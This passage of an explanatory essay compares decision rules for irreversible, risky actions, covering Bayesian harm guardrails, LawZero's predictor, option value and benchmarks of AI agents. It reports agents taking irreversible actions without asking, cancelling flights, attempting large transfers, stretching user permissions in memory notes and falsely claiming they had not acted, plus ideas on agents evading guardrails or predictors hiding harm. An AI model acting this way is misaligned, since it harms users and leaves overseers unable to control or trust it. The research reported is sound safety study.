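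Averaging over models can hide a dangerous one, while planning for the worst model gives too much influence to an absurd one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) looks for a rule between the two. It uses a guardrail, a program that rejects an AI agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

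In one thought experiment, each member of a committee of wise people has a different theory of the world. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote could go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate, it can never underestimate the harm. But some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so whoever applies this rule needs a way to exclude the implausible ones.

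A *theory* here gives probabilities for everything the arbiter might observe and for harm after any action. Each theory starts with a *prior*, its probability before any data arrive. To get its *posterior*, its probability given the data, the arbiter multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescales the results for all the theories so that they add up to one.

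Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.0236, which is the average estimate of harm. If the third theory is true, the average understates the danger by a factor of more than eight.

The first bound applies to independent observations from the same source. The arbiter picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, here the third, and uses that theory's probability of harm, 0.2, as the bound. With enough data, the true theory will have the highest posterior. From then on, the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger, so its probability of harm is at least as high and the bound holds. The proof doesn't show how much data is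 enough, which an arbiter needs to know when facing an irreversible choice.

The second bound drops the assumption of independence, which fails whenever the arbiter's earlier choices affect what it observes. Bad luck can then permanently lower the true theory's posterior, but the bound limits how far it is likely to fall. Bengio and colleagues show that the reciprocal of that posterior never rises on average. They compare it to the value of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The probability that such a share multiplies in value by 20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise buying it would be profitable. More generally, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

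The arbiter can therefore ignore theories whose posterior is very low. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate of harm is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

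In the example, the third theory has a posterior of 0.1 out of a total of 1, so the arbiter keeps it only if α is at most 0.1. The second has 0.3 out of 0.9, so the arbiter keeps it if α is at most a third.

| α | Theories kept | Estimate of harm | Confidence if the priors were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all three | 0.2 | about 85% |
| 0.3 | first and second | 0.01 | about 10% |

With α at 0.3, the supposedly cautious estimate is less than half the plain average. A veto threshold of 0.01 would allow the action, although the plain average is more than twice that threshold. The rule helps an arbiter only when α is low. A simpler version of the bound keeps every theory and divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. With equal priors and 95% confidence, this gives a limit of 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

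### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. Each episode had ten arms and lasted at most 25 steps. An arm had up to ten features, and a hidden list of the valuable ones determined its average reward. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists corresponded to a theory. If a reward exceeded a set threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. This rule imitates a business in which the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous.

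The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. One used the bound for independent data, although the data were not independent. Another used the general bound with various values of α. A third used the plain average over theories, and a fourth used the true probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail would not know. Each rejected any arm whose estimated probability of exploding was above a limit, and the episode ended if no arm passed.

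The general bound rejected almost everything when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and many episodes ended in an explosion. Allowing more actions increased the reward up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1, explosions came so early that the reward started to fall. Middle values of α did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The independent-data bound was about as conservative as the general bound with a low α.

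Many explosions still occurred with the guardrail that used the true probabilities when the limit was 0.1, because small permitted risks add up over an episode.

Over all actions, the general bound overestimated the probability of harm much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was high. Most of the overestimates were for safer actions, where they help least. A guardrail can therefore have a good overall record but still fail on the actions that matter most.

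With 1,024 equally likely theories and 95% confidence, the guarantee would also have required α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. The experiment suggests that the agent can do very little when α is that low. The test doesn't show how the guardrail would perform with a model of the wrong form, because the researchers could calculate the posterior exactly and the true theory was always among the 1,024.

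### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the true theory has to be among those the arbiter considers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and two theories, one giving heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, no matter how many tosses there are.

They reply that with independent data the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. This helps with ordinary prediction but much less with rare harm. A theory that describes the disks perfectly except for a one-in-10,000 power surge is very close to the truth by this measure, yet that surge may be the only event that would destroy the archive.

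*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing, argues that the guarantee is circular. To know that the list contains the true theory, someone would need to check that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is most of the safety problem. The essay overlooks the reply about the closest theories, but its objection holds for anyone who wants to rely on the stated confidence.

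Another objection is that nothing limits how cautious the rule can be. A theory may fit all the data and still predict that a harmless action is harmful, and an arbiter that never takes the action can't collect the evidence that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, so that the system learns without taking the risk itself.

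Recorded harm may also differ from actual harm. Suppose two theories differ only in that one predicts actual harm and the other predicts what the harm detector will record. While the detector works, no data can distinguish them. If it fails, the data will favour the theory about records, and the system will learn to treat undetected harm as safe. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a low enough α, the arbiter very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the detector counts as harm under the correct theory, the system can avoid the first act of tampering. This doesn't cover a detector that breaks by itself, and it requires the low α that made the bandit agent almost useless.

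All of this assumes an oracle that can calculate the posterior. One co-author, introducing the work in a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, agreed that obtaining the oracle is probably the hard part. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, is hopeful because more computing power brings an estimate closer to the true posterior, even with no new data. That would reduce calculation errors, but the posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor or the right theory is missing. Bengio also warns that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimator.

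### LawZero's 2026 safety case

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build a predictor that has no goals of its own and can screen other systems' actions. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses the averaged posterior instead of the most cautious theory. It withholds a prediction if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the *log-odds* of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a threshold α. This α is unrelated to the earlier one.

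Log-odds give heavy weight to changes in small probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block a release that raised the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It would allow a release that raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.40, because the log-odds rise by only 0.44, although the increase in probability is a hundred times larger. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious option. According to the paper, cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and an archive on failing disks is such a case.

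A different danger is that training might produce a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way. The main theorem bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training scores before training starts. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If the first were one in a million and the second were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. The proof is simple once both numbers are given. The paper does not measure either number, but argues that both should be small, partly because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

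The 2026 case still requires one of the models considered to be correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this by noting that their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. But a correct model may still start with very little weight, because their prior falls exponentially with description length. If each extra bit halves the prior, a true theory 100 bits longer than its simplest rival starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the rival's weight. The 2024 bound would then need an α so small that the arbiter would have to keep almost every theory.

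The safety case also measures harm according to the posterior, not the world. The paper says that its theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect a hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise says that the case rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. An honest mistake is the main worry for the archive, since nobody suspects the engineers of hiding anything.

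*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining LawZero's predictor with independent verification and operational controls. This fits Ord and colleagues' advice to add independent arguments, as long as the checks don't rely on the predictor's model of the world.

### How much each rule depends on the tail

Suppose a proposal has a benefit of 100 units and could cause a loss of a million. The stated probability of that loss is one in a million, but allowing for a flawed model raises it to 101 in a million, as in the first example.

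| Rule | Stated risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 99 | −1 |
| Variance penalty at 0.001 | −901 | about −101,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 80 | −1,920 |
| Veto at 0.001 | passes | passes |
| Veto at 0.00001 | passes | fails |

Risk-adjusted ranking is the method most sensitive to tail probabilities, at least when its score responds to the size of rare losses. The correction moves CVaR twenty times as far as expected value, and the variance penalty about a thousand times as far. Value at risk at 5% doesn't move, because it excludes harms this rare. Expected value's sensitivity to the tail probability is proportional to the possible loss, so when that loss is vast, expected value can also depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure.

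A veto needs much less information, because it depends only on whether the risk is above or below the limit. An error by a factor of a hundred doesn't change the decision if both figures are on the same side, as with the limit of 0.001. Constrained optimisation has the same advantage when the limit is on the probability of harm, but not when it is on CVaR. The advantage also disappears when the owners set a limit far below the chance that the model is wrong. At 0.00001, the proposal passes if the arbiter accepts the engineers' figure and fails if the arbiter allows for a mistake in their argument, so the decision depends on two numbers that the engineers probably never estimated.

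## What changes when an action cannot be undone

An arbiter who doubts the engineers' figures can sometimes get better ones by waiting, but approving an irreversible action gives up that chance. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out what the chance is worth to a planner deciding whether to develop a wild site. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

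### The value of waiting to learn

Suppose that building on the site yields 10 in each of two periods and cannot be undone. If the planner leaves the site alone, it yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it proves to be worth either 0 or 34, with equal probability, perhaps because biologists will know by then whether one of its plants makes a useful drug.

| Plan | First period | Second period | Average total |
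|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Leave the site alone and learn nothing | 0 | 17 on average | 17 |
| Leave the site alone, learn its worth, then choose | 0 | 34 or 10 | 22 |

A planner who compares only the first two plans builds, because 20 is more than 17. But a planner who will know the site's worth by the second period can wait, then keep the site if it is worth 34 and build on it if it is worth nothing. That plan averages 22, so waiting is better. The difference of 5 between the last two plans is the *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it exists only where there is also uncertainty and something to learn.

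If X is the second-period value of building and Y is the second-period value of keeping the site, the quasi-option value is

E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

where E is the average over what the planner might learn. By Good's theorem, it is never negative. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. A planner who cares only about averages should still wait.

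How much this matters depends on the cost of undoing the building. If the planner could demolish it and restore the site at cost c, building now and restoring only if the site proved valuable would average 32 − c/2. This is better than waiting if restoration costs less than 20. If restoration costs 24 or more, it is never worth paying for, so the building is irreversible in practice.

Businesses face the same choice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, says that firms cannot recover most of what they invest but can often delay investing until they know more. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measured the value of delay as the value of the best plan when the firm can delay minus the value of the best plan when it must invest now or never. For the site, this is 22 minus 20, or 2.

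Fisher argued that this measure equals the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reports that Mensink and Requate corrected this in 2005, and works out the exact relation. The quasi-option value of 5 is what learning adds for a planner who has already decided not to build yet. The planner also gives up 3 by not building, since building now is worth 20 and never building is worth 17. Subtracting that 3 from the 5 gives Dixit and Pindyck's 2. Either figure leads to the right decision if the planner uses it consistently, but adding the 5 to the 22 would count the learning twice.

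Starting immediately can also be better than waiting, even when waiting would provide useful information. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now gains 1 on average. Waiting one period reveals the return, so the investor can start only in the good case and gain 3 half the time, which averages 1.5 but arrives a period later. If the investor values a gain next period at less than two thirds of the same gain now, starting immediately is better.

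### When the prospect of learning favours acting

The idea that expecting to learn more favours keeping options open became known as the *irreversibility effect*. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved it for all-or-nothing choices. Better information can raise the average value of waiting but never lower it, and it can't change the average value of an irreversible action, because nobody can respond to the information afterwards. So if waiting is best with poor information, it is also best with better information.

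Epstein called this result trivial and then analysed choices about how much to do. In one case, a planner decides how much farmland to pave and can later pave more but never less. The prospect of better information is again a reason to pave less now, but only if some possible news would make the planner want more farmland than remains and other news would not.

Epstein showed that whether the prospect of learning more later makes people save more depends on their aversion to risk, even though money spent today can't be recovered. Suppose someone decides twice how much to save. The first round of saving earns nothing, and the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter.

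| Relative risk aversion | Share saved at first, if the return becomes known too late | Share saved at first, if it becomes known before the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | no effect | no effect |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

For people with an aversion of 2, doubling their spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. If they learn the return in time, they can use their savings better, so they need to save less and they spend more now. People with an aversion below 1 save more, because each saved dollar has become more useful.

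This dispute became important in climate policy, where many economists had argued that the prospect of learning more about the damage from warming was a reason to cut emissions faster now. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, one of which guarantees the irreversibility effect and the other its opposite. The working-paper version also adapted an empirical model and found that, for most of the values tried, the prospect of learning was a reason to make smaller cuts now.

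*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* replies that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. It agrees that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which fits Epstein's result for savers with a high aversion.

The archive table offers only whole repairs, so Epstein's simple result applies to it. Better information about a repair can only make waiting more attractive, but waiting may still not be the best option, because delay can itself be irreversible. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes two opposing irreversibilities. Society cannot recover the money it spends on reducing pollution, which favours waiting, and it cannot quickly remove the pollution that builds up while it waits, which favours acting.

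In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years this figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal chance. In an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $500 million. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage is $30 yields $87 million more.

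This calculation assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, the decision changes, and adopting the policy now is better than waiting by $162 million. Greater uncertainty about the damage makes waiting better again. With possible values of $0 and $40, waiting is better by $506 million at the 2% rate and by $341 million at 1%. The average damage is unchanged, but society would have more reason to regret spending the $2 billion if the damage turned out to be low.

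The classic argument also assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone acts. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's result was for this case. Suppose instead that the planner can learn the site's worth only by starting construction. Building on a tenth of the site yields 1 in the first period and reveals whether the site is valuable. If it is, the planner leaves the rest undeveloped, for a second-period total of 31.6. If not, the planner develops all of it, for a total of 10. This plan averages 21.8, against 20 for building everywhere and 17 for doing nothing, so a small irreversible step is now the best choice. The archive's engineers could similarly learn by trying a repair on a single disk that holds little of value.

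### How each rule treats the option to wait

The archive table lists waiting at zero, which assumes that the arbiter will learn nothing and do nothing later. Suppose that a week of monitoring would show whether repair B is safe, as the free diagnostic did. Waiting is then worth about 79, compared with 50 for carrying out B now. If the disks have a probability q of failing during the week, waiting is worth about 79 − 1,079q, because a failure loses both the archive and the chance to repair it. Waiting is therefore better than carrying out B now if q is below about 0.027.

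An expected-value comparison should therefore include waiting as an option, valued by the choices the arbiter could make afterwards. It then needs no extra penalty for irreversibility. An arbiter who values waiting at zero will act too soon even if every risk in the table is correct. The right value is hard to estimate because it depends on what the arbiter will learn, how soon, and which repairs will still be possible. Those estimates all rely on the same understanding of the disks, which may be wrong.

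If waiting is worth W, a repair with benefit b and probability of loss p is better than waiting when

p < (b − W) / L.

When L is 1,000, each unit of W lowers the acceptable risk by 0.001. If W is 20, the limit for D falls from 0.03 to 0.01. If W is 70, as it would be if the disks had a 0.8% chance of failing during the week of monitoring, the limit for B is also 0.01. A fixed veto at 0.01 would then give the right answer for B without anyone having to model what they might learn during that week.

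This is a good argument for a strict veto when the arbiter expects to learn a lot but can't estimate how much that is worth. However, the veto stays just as strict once there is nothing left to learn. If monitoring ends without resolving anything, W returns to zero while the veto still rules out B and C. Owners who adopt a veto for this reason should set a date to review it.

A limit on the probability of irreversible harm works similarly. Building now has a 0.5 chance of destroying a site worth 34, while waiting to learn has none, so any strict limit rules out building now, even if the planner has only a vague idea of what a valuable site is worth. But the limit also rules out building now when nobody will learn anything by waiting, which leaves the planner 3 worse off. A limit can even lead an arbiter to refuse the information that makes waiting worthwhile, as in Blau's dilemma.

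Risk-adjusted scores can favour the irreversible action. Building now pays exactly 20. Waiting to learn pays either 34 or 10, with a higher average. Waiting scores 10 under CVaR at 5%, 16 under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, and 19.1 with a variance penalty of 0.02. All three scores are below 20, so an arbiter who used any of them would build.

The result depends on whether the planner records the preserved site as a gain or the destroyed site as a loss. If the destroyed site is recorded as a loss, building now yields 20 or −14, waiting to learn yields 10 or 0, and all three scores now favour waiting. Expected value favours waiting by 2 under either method. The scores change because they depend on the spread of outcomes, and when the preserved site is recorded as a gain, the uncertainty about its worth appears only in the plan that keeps it. An arbiter who ranks proposals by a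 risk-adjusted score should therefore record lost opportunities as losses.

### Penalties for lost options

Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers tried to make AI agents keep options open without predicting which ones would matter. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. Their penalty compares the states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as doing nothing. It is the average, over all states s, of

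max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s)),

where R is between 0 and 1 and is higher for states that are easier to reach. Suppose a room has 100 possible arrangements and half of them include an unbroken vase. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer reach those 50. If it could easily have reached all 100 before, the penalty is 0.5. Moving the vase costs nothing if the robot can move it back.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation* in 2019. They gave an agent a set of extra goals, which could be random, and penalised any action that changed the agent's ability to pursue them. For each goal, the penalty is the absolute difference between what the agent could achieve after the action and after doing nothing, so the agent is also penalised for gaining a lot of new power.

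Both penalties are meant to produce the same caution as quasi-option value, but without requiring an estimate of what an option might be worth. They therefore don't distinguish valuable options from worthless ones. Relative reachability would penalise the planner equally for building on a site that was certainly worthless and for building on one that might be worth 34, if both made the same number of states unreachable.

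The choice of baseline also causes a problem when doing nothing would lead to harm. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the result with what would have happened without the agent, the agent has a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

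In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed that a penalty based on a single random goal could reduce side effects in SafeLife, a more complex test environment, with little loss in task performance. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might escape such penalties by building a second agent to do the work. Later checks on software agents have drawn on other research. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites neither penalty and traces its measure of reversibility to classical planning and to learning systems that estimate whether they can return to an earlier state.

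### Asking for help before an irreversible step

Asking an expert can be better than waiting because the answer may come sooner. If an expert could tell the planner today what the site will be worth, the planner would build now and gain 20 if the answer was 0, and preserve the site if the answer was 34. The average is 27, compared with 22 for waiting and 20 for building without asking, so the planner should pay up to 5 for the answer.

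An agent that must act many times can't ask for help with every decision. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study how often it has to ask. The agent faces a series of situations, and in any of them it can ask a mentor what to do. Its payoff in each situation is its chance of avoiding catastrophe there, and the product of these payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

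Their first result is that, in general, any agent either keeps asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of situations for as long as it runs, or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an agent could learn it in a setting where mistakes were recoverable, an agent can perform almost as well as the mentor while the share of situations in which it asks shrinks toward zero. A second 2025 paper by Plaut and co-authors, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the result to settings where one action affects the situations that follow.

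The agent asks the mentor for help when a situation is too different from those it already has answers for, so the guarantee depends on a good measure of similarity. If two repairs look alike to the agent but only one puts strain on the disks, it may reuse the wrong answer. The mentor also has to be available before the deadline, and a failing disk may not leave enough time.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that current tests discourage AI agents from asking questions. A test that scores only completed tasks rewards an agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right. The paper cites earlier work showing that graders for web agents give zero to both an agent that stops and one that leaks a user's credit card.

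One proposed check blocks an agent's next action if the action lacks a required detail, the agent can't confirm the facts it depends on, or nobody has authorised a commitment of that size. The agent then asks a specific question, makes one limited check or hands the task over. In 144 scenarios with seven model families, the check blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, and usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the agent had authority to act. That trade-off could be acceptable for reversible mistakes, but a check that misses about one hazardous action in ten would not be enough to protect the archive.

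### Whether an arbiter can recognise an irreversible action

An arbiter can't wait or ask at the right moment unless it recognises that the next action is hard to undo. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. The agent has to get both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

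The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores may be out of date. A more lasting finding may be that, among pairs attempted by the same model, success at acting was close to independent of success at stopping.

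About half of the tasks asked the agent to make a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for information. The models stopped correctly in 58.5% of the first group and 61.8% of the second, and refused at almost the same rate in both (63.0% and 62.0%). This suggests that the models did not take more care when an action would change something. The evidence about irreversibility is indirect, because some of these changes are easy to undo and the two groups contained different tasks.

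In 17.8% of the tasks where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but failed to say that it was stopping. In 19.7% it went ahead. In another 2.6%, or 115 runs, it went ahead and then claimed that it hadn't. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

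In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen that reason. More monitoring would not have helped in those cases, although the value of waiting comes from monitoring.

### Checking for a way back

POLAR, rather than the agent, decides whether an action can go ahead. Before each action that would change a record, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It relies on rules that a person writes in advance, which record for each action whether another action reverses it exactly, reverses it under some condition or makes up for it at a loss. Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. For example, if the author of the rules has 0.95 confidence that a cancellation makes up for a booking, and the fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.855. The action's score is the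 lowest score in the sequence, and POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80, which makes this a veto threshold on reversibility instead of on the probability of harm.

Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and company. Average task scores rose in eight combinations. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest agent's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One model's score in the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

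The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact reversals, which blocked almost every change because the airline rules contain no exact reversals. This version raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. Blocking almost every change therefore worked as well as looking for ways to undo changes, at least for a weak agent that often makes wrong ones.

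The losses in the shop point to another weakness: a reversibility score doesn't measure whether anyone wants the action or how much harm it could do. POLAR's most frequent blocks there were on returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are hard to reverse but may be exactly what the customer asked for. The evaluation also measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the system to be safer than a simple rule that blocks most changes.

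POLAR's main advantage is that a person can inspect its reasons, but the airline results depend on the threshold. In a sample of logged airline decisions where the agent had at least one candidate action, some candidate passed in every case at a threshold of 0.50, in 36.6% of cases at 0.80 and in 17.6% at 0.85. POLAR can also approve an action that has an irreversible side effect if whoever writes the rules forgets to record that effect.

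### Permission that spreads from small tasks to large ones

An agent that normally asks before an irreversible step may stop asking because of a user's remark about a trivial one. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. They gave each agent one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

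In a new session with the note loaded, the agent worked on one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, in which asking the user or running a simple check would have revealed a problem. A model rated the stakes out of ten, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. Liang and colleagues counted how often the agent took an irreversible action without asking or checking.

| Model | No memory | With its own note |
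|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | below 1% | 66% to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | below 1% | 35% to 58% |

The ranges cover coding and everyday tasks, with checks by either the user or the agent. All the permissions came from coding tasks, but the effect was about as strong in everyday tasks. The notes also led agents to skip checks that would not have interrupted the user.

The agents' notes were part of the problem. Liang and colleagues rated 599 of them and found that 93% gave broader permission than the user had. One agent recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions "(e.g., deletions)" and added "Just proceed." But the two models in the table also acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases when they had the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. How broad a note looked did not reliably predict what an agent would do with it, so a reviewer who reads only the notes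 could miss the danger.

These tests mostly used one family of models, and the team designed the tasks to bring out the failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The comparison with the same agents without memory is still strong evidence that the notes caused the change. The lesson for an arbiter is to limit the stakes of every permission to proceed without asking, and to enforce that limit outside the agent that benefits from the permission.

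## How small permitted risks add up over many decisions

An agent with standing permission to act will use it many times, and an arbiter with a fixed veto threshold will approve many proposals that just pass. If each action has an independent probability p of causing irreversible harm, the probability that n actions cause it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a hundred actions at 0.01, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63.

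| Probability of harm per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 (repair C) | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.002 (repair D) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Repair D passes a veto threshold of 0.01 every time, but after 500 such repairs a loss is more likely than not. A threshold for each action therefore limits the total risk only if someone also limits the number of actions. Keeping the total risk of a hundred actions to 0.01 would require a threshold of about 0.0001, which none of the four repairs meets. Bengio and colleagues calculate that in their exploding bandit, 25 actions with a 0.1 chance of harm each would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

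These figures assume that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that 0.01 is the chance that the method destroys every disk of this type, and that otherwise it is harmless. The chance of any loss in a hundred repairs is then only 0.01, and one successful repair shows that the method is safe. An owner with a hundred archives loses one on average in both cases, but in the second case loses either all of them or none.

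### Two permitted acts that are forbidden together

Philosophers raise this problem as an objection to thresholds. In Smith and Jackson's case of the two skiers, the marksman may shoot either skier but not both, because only the combined risk exceeds the threshold. This violates Huemer's principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, then doing both is right. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. The skiers case is different because shooting one skier has no effect on the other.

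Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by applying it to each person who could object. On their view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 0.09 chance of being wrongly killed. Similarly, an arbiter may carry out D on a hundred archives with different owners because each owner faces a risk of 0.002, even though the chance that somebody loses an archive is 0.18. The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the problem returns when all the risks fall on the same person, as they do when one archive needs a hundred repairs.

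Tarsney defends judging each choice alone. Someone who accepts an absolute rule against lying may not lie now even to avoid telling five lies later, so under such a theory we don't trade one choice against another or evaluate a series separately. Tarsney also shows that this view has a serious drawback. Suppose a person may take a 0.01 risk of killing someone innocent to save ten others. A thousand people may then each do the same, and if they all do, the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 0.99996. It is hard to see why one person could not take those thousand risks over a lifetime, or all at once with a single button. If the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, that person is killing ten to save 10,000, which the absolute rule was supposed to forbid.

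A defender of the rule could block this argument by giving each person a lifetime allowance of risk. Tarsney finds that implausible, because it could forbid one person a risk that another may take, only because of what the first person did years ago. Huemer raises a similar objection using juries. If the limit on convicting the innocent is 5%, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need 95%. If every jury's verdicts counted toward one total, the standard of proof would approach certainty as trials accumulated.

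These are good objections to a lifetime allowance for jurors, but they are weaker for the archive, because its owner wants to limit the chance of losing it, whoever does the repairs. Every repair therefore counts toward the same total risk, and a risky repair may mean that later ones have to be gentler.

An arbiter who maximises expected value avoids the paradox, because expected losses and benefits both add up. If two repairs are each worth doing and neither affects the other, then doing both is also worthwhile. This arbiter would carry out D on all hundred archives, for a benefit of 3,000 and an expected loss of 200, and would give no separate weight to the 0.18.

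### Dividing a total over many steps

Control engineers often start by limiting the total risk over a whole operation. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) compares limiting a racing car's chance of hitting the wall at any one instant with limiting its chance of crashing at any point in the race. The whole-race limit is harder to calculate with but more natural for whoever runs the car.

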